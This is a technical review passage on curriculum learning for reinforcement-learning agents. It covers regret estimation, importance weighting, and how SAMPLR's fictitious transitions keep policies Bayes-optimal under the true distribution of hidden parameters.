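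Beukman and colleagues give two reasons why stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of these benchmarks, one policy can do well on every level, so there is no irreducible regret. Existing methods also measure regret too inaccurately to single out the levels where it can't be reduced.

Rutherford and colleagues provide evidence for the second point. They took a policy trained with Prioritized Level Replay on a simulated navigation task in which a robot senses obstacles by laser, and collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For each level, they computed the two standard scores, MaxMC and positive value loss. They define a level's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves it. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with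 learnability, but varied so much that many mastered levels scored highly. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its own return poorly when it can see so little. True regret worked well as a score where they could compute it.

Random outcomes make the estimates worse. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in the middle of a long corridor with a goal at one end. Even an agent that searches perfectly will sometimes do better or worse than it predicted, because it can't know which end to try first. A score based on prediction errors counts these errors as potential for learning, and highly variable rewards can make the score arbitrarily large. The researchers instead tried scoring each level by the spread of returns over 12 extra episodes. This gave no overall improvement on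 16 video games, and they note that it can't separate skill from luck when the rewards themselves are random.

Learnability, p(1 − p), has a similar weakness. It is highest when the success rate p is 0.5, which is what an agent achieves by guessing between two equally likely answers. In the fruit task, though, scoring by learnability would not in itself favour either hidden fruit, unlike scoring by regret or its estimates. An agent that eats the apple with probability x succeeds with probability x on apple levels and 1 − x on banana levels, so p(1 − p) is the same for both.

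### Regret estimates and convergence in 2025 and 2026

Calculating exact regret still takes a lot of computation. One approach trains a separate policy to near-optimality for every parameter value it checks, so with a fixed amount of computation, better estimates mean fewer values, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Recent methods approximate regret in different ways. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses positive value loss, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability. In language-model training, *Frontier Learning* (2026) estimates the regret on a problem as 1 minus the success rate if the model has solved it at least once, and zero otherwise. A model that guesses at a question with four options would have an expected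 regret estimate of about 0.65 after eight attempts, although guessing again would teach it nothing.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a new estimate of regret called maximised negative advantage. At each step of an episode, it adds the reward so far to the return the agent still expects. It then takes the highest of these totals and subtracts what the agent finally achieved. The score is high when the agent falls well short of the return it expected at some point in the episode, whereas positive value loss is high when an episode goes better than predicted. To keep out impossible levels, it gives zero to any level that the agent has never solved. In mazes where the agent sometimes had to find a key first, Prioritized Level Replay did much better with this score than with either standard one.

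The estimate assumes a deterministic environment, so it counts bad luck as regret. For example, a level whose reward is a coin toss gets a positive score after every losing toss. In the fruit task, an agent that almost always eats the banana expects a return of about 3. It usually gets nothing on an apple level, so the new score there is positive, and it gets 10 on a banana level, so the score there is about zero. The new score therefore ranks the two levels in the same order as true regret, while positive value loss reverses that order. A more accurate estimate would therefore bring back the cycling and stagnation that poor estimates conceal, as Beukman and colleagues predicted.

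The guarantees for PAIRED and Robust Prioritized Level Replay apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, and nothing ensured that it would. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the first guarantee of convergence. Its adversary assigns a probability to each level in a fixed buffer and adjusts the probabilities much faster than the agent learns. An entropy bonus keeps the adversary from concentrating on a single level.

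Training is proven to eventually reach a policy that small changes to its weights can't noticeably improve, though this may not be the best policy overall. The proof covers regret and worst-case return but not learnability, and the practical version of the method drops some of the proof's assumptions. On mazes where true regret could be computed, the method strongly outperformed all others in the CVaR test.

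Convergence helps the agent reach the objective, but the objective can still be wrong for the deployment. In the fruit task, an agent that converged perfectly to minimax regret would still eat the apple 3 times in 13. The entropy bonus changes this slightly by pushing the adversary to weight all stored levels more equally. If engineers fill the buffer by sampling from the true distribution, this pushes the adversary's weighting towards the true frequencies.

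### When the frequencies are unknown

The true q was known in all these comparisons, which favours the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose instead that an engineer picks a policy before learning q. The table shows the average return of four policies at three possible values:

| Policy | q = 0.3 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eat the banana | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Minimax regret (apple 3 times in 13) | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
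| Worst-case return (apple 10 times in 13) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Always eat the apple | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Always eating the banana is best at the first two values of q but earns 1.7 less than the best policy at the third. The worst-case policy guarantees a return of 2.3 but earns far less than the best policy if bananas turn out to be common. The minimax-regret policy is never the best of the four, but across all values of q it has the smallest maximum loss from not knowing q, at 2.31, compared with 3 for always eating the banana and 7.69 for the worst-case policy.

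This supports minimax regret when an engineer knows nothing about the frequencies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* likewise argues that a bound on worst-case regret ensures reasonable behaviour even under the least favourable conditions. Robust objectives also suit parameters with no frequencies to estimate, such as the mass of one robot that nobody can weigh. They are less suitable for a delivery company that has records of every parcel's weight, because an adversary would ignore most of that data.

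Robust training can raise average performance. In tests of agents cooperating with unfamiliar partners, *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) found that training for worst-case return gave the best average results and training for minimax regret the second best. Both beat a method trained on a fixed mix of partners, which the researchers had expected to do best with the training partners. They suggest that the adversary's changing choice of partners acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. If so, the benefit came from the choice of training partners, and training for a different objective could have kept it.

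## Can the curriculum be kept close to the true distribution?

A robust objective changes the goal of training. Engineers can instead keep the original goal, the highest average return under P̄, and stop the curriculum from distorting it. To do this, they can restrict which levels the curriculum controls or change how much each episode counts when the policy's network updates.

### Drawing the hidden parameter from the true distribution

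The simplest correction has the simulator draw the hidden parameter from P̄ and lets the curriculum set everything else, such as the number of rooms or the shape of a track. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In their fruit experiment, naive grounding let the curriculum set the rooms but not the correct fruit.

With naive grounding, the next observation and reward have exactly the same probabilities after any history as they would under P̄, so a policy that is optimal in training is also optimal for the true frequencies of the hidden parameter. Naive grounding also keeps those frequencies constant during training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that a curriculum adds to the shifts that occur in all reinforcement learning, where the data changes whenever the policy does.

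The simulator has to redraw the hidden parameter, here the correct fruit, every time the agent plays a level. If the algorithm stored the correct fruit with the rooms, it would score and replay the two together, and the curriculum would again control which fruit is correct.

The draw also has to account for any correlation between the hidden parameter and the rest of the level. Suppose a tenth of real roads are in the mountains and the rest are in valleys. If 20 percent of mountain roads and 2 percent of valley roads are icy, then 3.8 percent of all roads are icy. If the curriculum picks mostly mountain roads and the simulator makes 3.8 percent of them icy, the policy learns to drive too fast in the mountains. The simulator should use the frequency of ice for the kind of road that the curriculum has chosen.

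Jiang and colleagues tested naive grounding on their icy racing tracks, where a car can neither accelerate nor brake on ice. The curriculum chose the shape of each training track, and the simulator drew the ice from the true distribution. After 5 million training steps, the cars drove on Formula 1 circuits, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. These are the average returns over ten runs, with standard errors:

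| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, Beta(1, 15) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 |

On the true distribution, naive grounding clearly beat the uncorrected curriculum. Its lead over domain randomization was smaller, about one and a half standard errors, but it used half as many network updates because the agent learned only from replayed levels. On tracks with 40 percent ice or more, naive grounding was no better than domain randomization.

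The likely reason is lack of practice on icy roads. Under Beta(1, 15), only about 35 roads in 1,000 have an ice rate of 20 percent or more, and naive grounding can't sample them more often. This does no harm in the fruit task, because apple levels need no special skill. But ice changes how the car moves throughout the episode, so the agent needs to have trained on it often.

### Matching the distribution is not enough to learn

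A benchmark of four-legged robots suggests that giving up the curriculum and training on the distribution the policy will face can waste much of the training. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 training methods on five simulated robots, with five runs per method and robot. The method chooses the terrain, which eight numbers describe (slope, stair height, gap width and so on). For robots that have physics randomization, the simulator draws new physics parameters for each batch of episodes. Naive grounding divides the parameters in the same way, although here engineers chose the physics ranges instead of using measured frequencies.

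Plain domain randomization over the full terrain range was not among the best methods for any robot, even when tested on new levels drawn from the same distribution it trained on. On the Go1 robot, it solved 35 percent of levels at a quarter of full difficulty, while a policy trained only on nearly flat terrain, at a tenth of full difficulty, solved 62 percent. The most consistent method starts on flattened versions of each terrain and restores the full slopes and steps as the robots succeed. It was in the leading group in 13 of 20 comparisons, but no method led in every comparison.

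The benchmark can't show whether the policies make the right decisions for real terrain, because nobody specified how common each terrain is. This matters because the robots have no sensor that shows the ground ahead, so the terrain is also a hidden parameter, one that the curriculum controls.

### Weighting episodes by how common they are

Importance weighting lets the curriculum choose every parameter, including the hidden one, and corrects for its choices afterwards. Each episode counts in the policy's updates in proportion to

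w(θ) = P̄(θ) / P(θ).

Levels that are too common in training get a weight below 1, and levels that are too rare get a weight above 1. The weighted average over the training distribution then equals the plain average over the true one, because P(θ) cancels:

E_{θ∼P}[w(θ) · J(π, θ)] = Σ_θ P(θ) · (P̄(θ)/P(θ)) · J(π, θ) = E_{θ∼P̄}[J(π, θ)].

In the fruit task, suppose the apple is correct in 90 percent of training levels but only 70 percent of real ones. Apple levels get a weight of 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, and banana levels get 0.3/0.1 = 3. The weighted return is 0.9 × 0.78 × 3 = 2.1 for always eating the apple and 0.1 × 3 × 10 = 3.0 for always eating the banana. These are the true average returns at q = 0.7, so the agent learns to eat the banana even though the apple is correct in most training levels.

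Now suppose that half of all training roads are icy, compared with 5 percent of real roads. An icy episode gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a dry one gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Unequal weights make the data less informative on average. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an estimate of about the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

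If half of 1,000 episodes have weight 0.1 and half have weight 1.9, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (500 × 0.1² + 500 × 1.9²), or about 552, so the policy gets roughly 55 percent of the value of its training episodes.

The weights also undo much of the curriculum's intended benefit. The 500 icy episodes have a total weight of 50, the same as 50 icy episodes would have in 1,000 roads drawn from the true distribution. Averaging over 500 episodes instead of 50 does reduce the random error in the training signal about ice to about a third. But ice still accounts for only a twentieth of the total weight, so a network with limited capacity or training time will still mostly learn to drive on dry roads. SAMPLR avoids this problem by leaving the weights alone and changing the outcomes that the agent trains on, using what Jiang and colleagues call fictitious transitions.

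### When the weights become unstable

Importance weights become large when the curriculum rarely samples conditions that are common in reality. Suppose 95 percent of real roads are dry, but the curriculum makes 99 percent of roads icy. A dry road then gets a weight of 0.95/0.01 = 95, and the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes falls to about 11. More than a third of 100-episode batches contain no dry road, and when one does appear, it dominates the update.

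The problem grows quickly with the number of random draws in a level, because the weight of the whole level is the product of the weights of its parts. Suppose each tile is icy independently, with a probability of 5 percent in reality and 50 percent in training. A road of ten dry tiles has a weight of 1.9¹⁰, about 613. Such roads make up 60 percent of real ten-tile roads but about 1 in 1,000 in training. Each extra tile multiplies the average squared weight by 1.81, so 1,000 training roads of ten tiles have an effective sample size of less than 3, and a million roads of 20 tiles have one of about 7. Even with a smaller shift, the problem appears on long roads. If 10 percent of training tiles are icy, the effective sample size for roads of 100 tiles is about 6.5 percent of the number sampled.

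The variance of the weights can be infinite. In the earlier example, a curriculum produced roads whose ice rates followed Beta(4, 4), while real rates follow Beta(1, 15). More than half of real roads have an ice rate below 5 percent, but only about 1 training road in 5,200 does. As the ice rate q approaches zero, the weight grows in proportion to 1/q³, so the average squared weight is infinite. Training would appear to go well until it sampled an almost ice-free road, which would have an enormous weight.

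Capping the weights brings back the error they were meant to correct. In the fruit example with 90 percent apple levels, a cap of 2 lowers the weighted return for eating the banana from 3.0 to 2.0. That is below the 2.1 for eating the apple, so the agent wrongly learns to eat the apple.

The method also needs the training probability P(θ), which is easy to find if an engineer chose the distribution but harder if levels are drawn from a replay buffer. For a parameter with two values, the engineer can add up the replay probabilities of the stored levels that have each value. For a continuous parameter, the engineer has to group or smooth the stored levels, say 4,000 of them, to get a density.

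### OFFER

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) applied importance weighting to reinforcement learning in simulators and chose the training distribution automatically. It was designed for rare but serious events, such as a wind that can crash a helicopter. Such events have a large effect on a policy's average return, but under ordinary sampling they appear too seldom for the policy to learn a response.

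OFFER alternates between two updates. The first runs an episode in the altered simulator, multiplies the policy's gradient by the importance weight, and adjusts the policy to increase its return under the true distribution. The second adjusts the training distribution to reduce the variance of that gradient. Users don't have to specify which events matter, because OFFER samples an event more often when that makes the gradient less noisy.

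The first test of OFFER used a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1 percent of episodes, the landscape shifted, which changed when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. These changes applied to a whole episode or not at all, so the weight was a single ratio rather than a long product. All results were averages over 48 runs.

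When the car could detect that a rare event was in progress, OFFER learned to sample such events about 80 percent of the time. A policy-gradient method without OFFER's changes to the training distribution learned to handle normal episodes but barely reduced the average penalty, which comes mostly from the rare ones.

In another version, the car couldn't tell the two kinds of episode apart, so it needed one way of driving for both. As with the fruit task and the icy road, the right compromise depended on the true frequencies. OFFER raised the share of rare events to about 90 percent, but its weights kept the compromise based on the true rate of 1 percent. It again did much better than the comparison method. It learned normal episodes more slowly at first, then caught up because what the car learned in rare episodes carried over.

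A rough calculation explains these shares. For the least noisy estimate, an event's share of the training data should be proportional to its true probability times the size of its contribution to the gradient. If rare episodes contribute 1,000 times as much, their best share is

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

Importance weighting can make estimates much more precise. If each normal episode had a penalty of 1 and each rare one a penalty of 1,000, single episodes drawn from the true distribution would have an average penalty of 11 and a standard deviation of about 99. If 90 percent of the sampled episodes were rare and were weighted correctly, the average would be the same, but the standard deviation would be less than 0.4. The effective sample size would be only about 10 percent of the actual one, so it can be a poor guide to precision when penalties differ this much between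 conditions. Importance weighting is most useful for rare conditions with very high stakes. For ordinary ice, where a mistake on one tile loses perhaps ten times what a correct choice gains, the best share of rare events is far smaller.

Ciosek and Whiteson prove that OFFER converges to a locally optimal policy, provided that the training distribution gives some probability to everything that can happen. They add that a poor training distribution only slows convergence, but their proof also assumes that the gradient estimates don't fluctuate extremely widely, and weights with infinite variance would generally break that assumption. Their other main test used a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a wall, and they didn't try OFFER on a physical machine. Jiang and colleagues note that OFFER also differs from their own work in its aim, because it maximises expected return and doesn't seek a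 policy that is good in every possible condition.

### Curricula that finish at the true distribution

A curriculum can also use the wrong frequencies for most of training and the right ones at the end. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the general problem as choosing a sequence of training distributions so that the final policy performs well on a target distribution μ. Published methods include self-paced learning, which balances the agent's current performance against terms such as closeness to the target, and optimal-transport methods, which gradually move probability from easy tasks to the target tasks, as *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

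If the last stage used the true q of 0.7 and lasted long enough, an agent in the fruit task would learn to eat the banana, whatever it had learned before. In the icy-road task, however, a last stage with the true distribution would contain as little ice as naive grounding does, and the network could lose skills it was no longer trained on.

*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) widens each parameter's range when it estimates that doing so would make the environments harder for the policy. An optional penalty discourages abrupt changes between stages. Many small steps can still take the curriculum far from the real distribution, because the penalty compares each stage only with the previous one and not with a target distribution.

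### Generating levels that resemble real ones

Engineers often cannot write down P̄, but they do have some examples of real conditions. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) starts from 512 levels drawn from the target distribution. Training on these alone leads to overfitting because the agent can learn to recognise individual levels, so DRED generates more levels of the same kind.

First, it trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each level into a short code and can decode a code back into a level. During training, it repeatedly picks pairs of the original levels, chooses codes between theirs, and decodes them into new levels. The agent plays each new level one or more times without learning from it. The level enters a buffer if the agent solved it and it scores higher than the lowest-scoring generated level already there.

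The agent learns only from levels in the buffer, which contains generated levels and all 512 originals. DRED favours levels on which the agent predicted its return badly. At first nearly all the training uses the originals, and the share that can include generated levels grows steadily until training ends.

The test was a maze in which the agent sees only the tiles near it. Moss is more common close to the goal and lava is more common far away, so a good policy moves toward moss. Each method was trained in five runs, and the percentages below are averages over the final policies from those runs. The distance column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the training levels and the 512 original levels, based on which tiles occur at each distance from the goal. It is zero for identical distributions.

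| Method | Distance from the originals | Solved, 2,048 new levels | Solved, 448 unusual levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 0.11 | 95% | 87% |
| Original levels, sampled uniformly | 0 | 77% | 40% |
| Original levels, prioritized replay | 0.29 | 79% | 45% |
| Domain randomization | 0.42 | 49% | 46% |
| ACCEL (edits high-scoring levels) | 0.38 | 36% | 31% |
| Robust Prioritized Level Replay | 0.46 | 29% | 19% |

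Agents trained with methods that ignored the 512 example levels did badly even on the kind of level most similar to those examples. Garcin and colleagues found that these agents had learned a different task, in which moss did not help them find the goal. The timing of the generated levels also mattered. Agents trained with a version of ACCEL that started with the 512 examples in its buffer, but did not limit the use of its own edited levels early in training, solved 57 percent of new levels. Agents trained with the same editing procedure and a gradual schedule solved 89 percent.

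Prioritized replay trained only on true levels, but its training distribution was 0.29 away from the true distribution, farther than DRED's. Replaying some levels more often than others changes their frequencies, so using only true levels doesn't guarantee that the training distribution matches the true one.

DRED's rule for accepting generated levels could have a similar effect on a hidden parameter. In the fruit task, an agent that always eats the banana solves only banana levels, so the rule would add only banana levels and reinforce the choice the agent had already made. The maze experiment doesn't test this, and its target distribution itself came from a level generator. Garcin and colleagues compare DRED, which approximates the true distribution from examples, with SAMPLR, which needs direct access to it.

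### Mixing in reference tasks

A simpler way to use examples is to play them at a fixed rate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, train a robot to drive through cluttered spaces with a teacher network that designs the tasks. At each step of the curriculum, the algorithm

- draws a task at random from a set of reference tasks, with probability ε, or
- lets the teacher design a task, with probability 1 − ε.

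The teacher designs a task by choosing a code for a variational autoencoder trained on the reference tasks. The teacher's reward is the robot's regret, estimated with a second agent as in PAIRED. The teacher also receives the previous task and the robot's score on it, so that it can match the difficulty to the robot's skill. *GACL* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) applies the same design to a four-legged robot moving over rough ground under low ceilings. In that experiment, the teacher began with moderately difficult tasks, made them easier while the robot struggled, and then made them harder.

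| Method | Success, navigation | Success, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Curriculum designed by experts | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CLUTR (a teacher that ignores past performance) | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Full method | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| Full method without reference tasks | 76.4% | 74.1% |

Both papers report the same navigation results, so these count as one experiment. The reported 6.8 percent improvement over CLUTR is relative, and the absolute difference is 5.2 percentage points. In the 2024 paper, the averages come from three runs with standard deviations of 2.5 to 5 points, so the lead is fairly small compared with the variation between runs. Removing the reference tasks eliminated nearly all the gain, and training on them without a curriculum did no better, so the improvement seems to depend on both the tasks and the curriculum.

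Wang and colleagues took their reference tasks from a program that generates obstacle courses, which stood in for the real world, and split its output 70 to 30 between training and testing. They also ran the 2024 navigation policy on a physical robot, which could get through a real course but sometimes failed. They give no success rate and attribute the failures to differences in physics that the method doesn't address. In the 2025 paper, they also acknowledge that the autoencoder may need a lot of real data and that changing ε as the robot learns might be better than keeping it fixed.

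### What a share of real samples does to hidden frequencies

The success rates measure whether the robot can do relevant tasks. Both robots sense at least part of their surroundings, so they can observe much of what varies between tasks, and the results provide little evidence about hidden parameters. The fruit task's threshold of 10/13, about 0.77, gives a sharper test.

If a fraction ε of training levels comes from the true distribution and the teacher supplies the rest, the apple is correct in a proportion

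ε · q + (1 − ε) · q_teacher

of training levels. Suppose the true q is 0.7, ε is one half, and the teacher has moved to levels where the apple is always correct. The proportion is 0.85, above the threshold, so the agent learns to eat the apple and loses 0.9 per episode after deployment. To keep the agent on the banana against such a teacher, more than 77 percent of the levels would have to be real. If the true q is 0.3, a third would be enough, because the teacher has farther to push.

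Mixing in real tiles limits how far the training frequencies can move from the true ones, but whether that limit is tight enough depends on the payoffs. In the earlier driving example, a car should cross a tile fast only if the chance of ice is below 1/11. If 5 percent of real tiles and 50 percent of the teacher's tiles are icy, an equal mix is 27.5 percent icy, and the car learns to drive slowly on every tile it can't judge. To learn the right speed, it would need more than 90 percent of its training tiles to come from the real distribution, which would leave little room for extra practice on ice.

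Importance weights can correct this, and the mixing limits how large the weights get. If a fraction ε of levels comes from P̄, the training distribution gives every level at least ε times its true probability, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. If half the levels are real, no weight exceeds 2, whatever levels the teacher chooses and however many tiles a road has. The effective sample size is also at least a fraction ε of the episodes. In the fruit example with a proportion of 0.85, the weights are 0.82 and 2, and the agent learns to eat the banana.

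Neither DRED nor GACL weights its episodes in this way. Doing so would require the true probability of each level, and both methods exist because engineers usually have only a sample. Even with the weighting, the icy episodes would count for no more than their real share.

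## How does SAMPLR train on rare conditions and keep the policy right for the real ones?

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay) changes what the agent learns from icy episodes but gives each one its full weight, whereas importance weighting shrinks their influence. A training distribution determines both which situations the agent practises in and what tends to happen after each action. Jiang and colleagues let the curriculum choose the situations but draw the outcomes from the ground-truth distribution.

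### The objective

The value V̄(π | τ), from the earlier analysis of when frequencies matter, is the return that policy π can expect from history τ onwards if the hidden parameters follow their real frequencies. SAMPLR maximises the average of this value over the histories that occur in training:

Ū_D(π) = E_{τ∼D}[V̄(π | τ)].

Here D is the distribution of training histories, which the curriculum can bias. If the training levels are sampled directly from P̄, the objective reduces to the ordinary average return.

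On the simulated icy roads, D can be very different from reality. When ice rates follow the true Beta(1, 15) distribution, only about 1 road in 60 has four or more icy tiles among its first ten. On a road with 40 percent ice, this happens about 6 times in 10, and a curriculum can replay such a road often. The policy then gets plenty of practice driving after it has met a lot of ice. But V̄ still uses the true chance that the next tile is icy, which after four icy tiles in ten is 5/26, or about 19 percent, not the replayed road's 40 percent.

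### How one training step works

SAMPLR keeps the level buffer and replay rule of Robust Prioritized Level Replay, and the agent still learns nothing from fresh levels. On a replayed level, each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent has reached some history τ on the replayed level.
2. A belief model draws new values θ′ for the hidden parameters from P̄(θ′ | τ), their probabilities given the history and the true frequencies. It also produces a state s′ that is consistent with both τ and θ′.
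3. The agent chooses an action a.
4. A simulator applies a to s′ and returns a reward r′ and a next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
5. The algorithm computes a prediction error from the fictitious transition, which it uses to update the agent.
6. The replayed level also moves on by one step, which produces the next history, and the algorithm discards the fictitious state.

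The belief model is the true probability of each state given the history:

B(s | τ) = Σ_θ′ P̄(s | τ, θ′) · P̄(θ′ | τ).

The prediction error is the standard one-step error of reinforcement learning,

δ = r′ + γV(next) − V(current),

where V is the network's own prediction of its future return and both predictions refer to fictitious states. A positive error means that the step went better than predicted, so the update makes the action more likely. The 2022 paper prints the formula with the two predictions swapped and without γ. That version would reward the agent for moving to states with worse prospects, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

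In practice, the training algorithm (PPO, a widely used method for updating policies) judges an action by its own error plus a shrinking share of the errors that follow:

δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

In the racing experiment, γ was 0.99 and λ was 0.9, so each error counted 0.89 times as much as the one before. The later errors come from histories that the biased level produced, but they add no bias if V is accurate, because the fictitious errors then average zero after every history. Early in training V is inaccurate, so the later errors can add some bias.

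The algorithm discards each fictitious state. If the agent continued from it, ice would appear only at its true rate and the icy histories would disappear, as they do with naive grounding.

### A step on the icy road

In the earlier example, crossing a dry tile fast earns 1 point, crossing an icy one fast loses 10, and driving slowly earns nothing. The curriculum replays a road where 40 percent of the tiles are icy. Crossing a tile fast there earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points on average, so ordinary training would teach the car to drive slowly from the start.

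SAMPLR instead copies the car's position and motion into a second simulator. The car hasn't crossed any tiles yet, so the belief model draws an ice rate from Beta(1, 15), perhaps 0.05, and then makes each tile ahead icy with that probability. Suppose the next tile comes up dry and the car enters it fast. If the network predicted a future return of 3.0 before the tile and predicts 2.8 after it, the error is

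1 + 0.99 × 2.8 − 3.0 = 0.77,

and the car becomes a little more likely to drive fast at the start of a road. About 1 draw in 16 is icy and produces a large negative error. Averaged over all draws, driving fast earns 0.31 points, so the car learns to start fast, which is right for real roads.

The real tile on the replayed road may well be icy, in which case the car skids. After ten tiles, the car may have met four icy ones. The belief model now draws the ice rate from Beta(5, 21), and driving fast earns (21 − 50)/26 = −1.1 on average. The car therefore learns from the same replayed road to start fast and to slow down once it has evidence of ice.

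The belief model redraws only the tiles the car hasn't reached. If the car is sliding across an icy tile when the algorithm copies its state, that tile stays icy in the second simulator, and the policy practices controlling a skid during the fictitious step. These situations come up much more often in training than they would on typical roads, and each one is given full weight.

### Off-belief learning

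Jiang and colleagues adapted fictitious transitions from a method for training teams of agents. In cooperative games, agents that train together tend to invent private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Two agents might settle on a rule that a hint about colour also means "play this card". A partner from another training run wouldn't know this rule and would misread the hint.

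Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent this by changing what an agent believes about the past. The agent learns a policy π₁ that is best on the assumption that everyone followed a fixed policy π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on. If π₀ is random play, a hint carries only its literal meaning, because a random player would give hints regardless of the cards. The value of a history τ is then

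V^{π₀→π₁}(τ) = the average of V^{π₁} over the game states that are probable after τ if everyone had followed π₀.

In a small test game, one player, Alice, sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and the other player, Bob, has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Ordinary agents learned to use the light, but it meant "dog" in about half of the training runs and "cat" in the other half, so pairs from different runs often lost 10 points. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 points with any partner. In two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, agents trained with an earlier method called SAD scored 23.97 with copies of themselves and only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Agents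 trained with off-belief learning scored 20.92 with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs.

A curriculum can be seen as another player that sets the parameters at the start of the episode and then does nothing. An agent trained this way learns to expect the conditions that player often chooses, such as icy roads. Jiang and colleagues instead train the agent as if the player had drawn the parameters from P̄.

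Hu and colleagues also considered a version without fictitious transitions, in which the team plays randomly up to some move and properly afterwards. They judged it inefficient because random play rarely reaches the positions that good players reach. Naive grounding has the same weakness, since it rarely produces icy roads to train on.

They also point out that giving an ordinary learner the correct beliefs as an extra input doesn't work, because the agents would still develop conventions. The same problem would arise on the road if the car had a display showing the correct chance of ice but trained on outcomes from roads the curriculum chose. It would learn that when the display reads 6 percent, ice covers perhaps 40 percent of the tiles ahead, so the correction has to be applied to the rewards and next states the agent learns from.

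Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict the hidden cards one at a time, and any errors in that network affect the policy. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later study of agents that learn to communicate, used exact beliefs to remove this source of error. Jiang and colleagues also used exact beliefs in their racing experiment.

### Why the bias in D does no harm, and when it does

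According to Remark 1 in the 2022 paper, a policy that maximises Ū_D is Bayes-optimal under P̄ after every history that can occur in D. This is because the policy's choice of action after one history doesn't restrict its choice after another. The average over D is therefore highest when the policy takes the best action after each history, and changing how often the histories occur doesn't change which action is best. For example, a car that practises the start of the road in 90 percent of cases and driving after four icy tiles in 10 percent should learn the same two speeds as one that practises them in the opposite proportions.

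The guarantee depends on the policy being able to tell the histories apart, but the racing policy in the paper had no memory. Its network received one 96-by-96-pixel image of the car and track, with a dashboard showing the latest action and the return, so it couldn't count the icy tiles it had crossed.

The bias can return if the policy has no memory. Suppose the car in the example has none and practises on 30-tile roads with 40 percent ice. The belief model's chance of ice on the next tile starts at 6 percent and rises as icy tiles accumulate, averaging about 21 percent over the road. Since the car can't tell one point on the road from another, it learns the single speed that suits a 21 percent chance. That is above the threshold of 1/11, so it drives slowly everywhere, though it should drive fast on real roads, which average only 6 percent ice. Fictitious transitions lower the average chance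 of ice in training from 40 percent to 21 percent, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

The belief model should use the same information as the policy. If it has evidence that the policy lacks, the curriculum determines how often that evidence is favorable or unfavorable, and the policy learns from the biased mixture. In the racing experiment, the belief model used an exact count of the icy tiles already crossed, which the simulator provided. A real car would have to estimate this from how it slid. The dashboard may have given the policy some of this evidence, since a car that keeps losing grip earns its return more slowly. The experiment showed no loss of return on the true distribution, but it doesn't show what a policy with memory would have gained.

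### Good decisions on rare levels

A policy can be nearly Bayes-optimal in the ordinary sense and still do badly in rare conditions. Suppose 1 percent of episodes are icy, and a policy matches the best one except on those episodes, where it scores 50 points lower. Its average return is only 0.5 points below the best. In the racing results, the standard error of the average return was 6 points or more, so a gap that small would go unnoticed. Training would also do little to correct it.

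Jiang and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A policy is robustly ε-Bayes-optimal if, on every level θ that can occur in reality,

Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε for every other policy π′.

Ū_θ(π) is the average of V̄(π | τ) over the histories that π produces on level θ. With ε = 0.5, the policy above would fail, because its shortfall of 50 on icy levels would count separately instead of being averaged.

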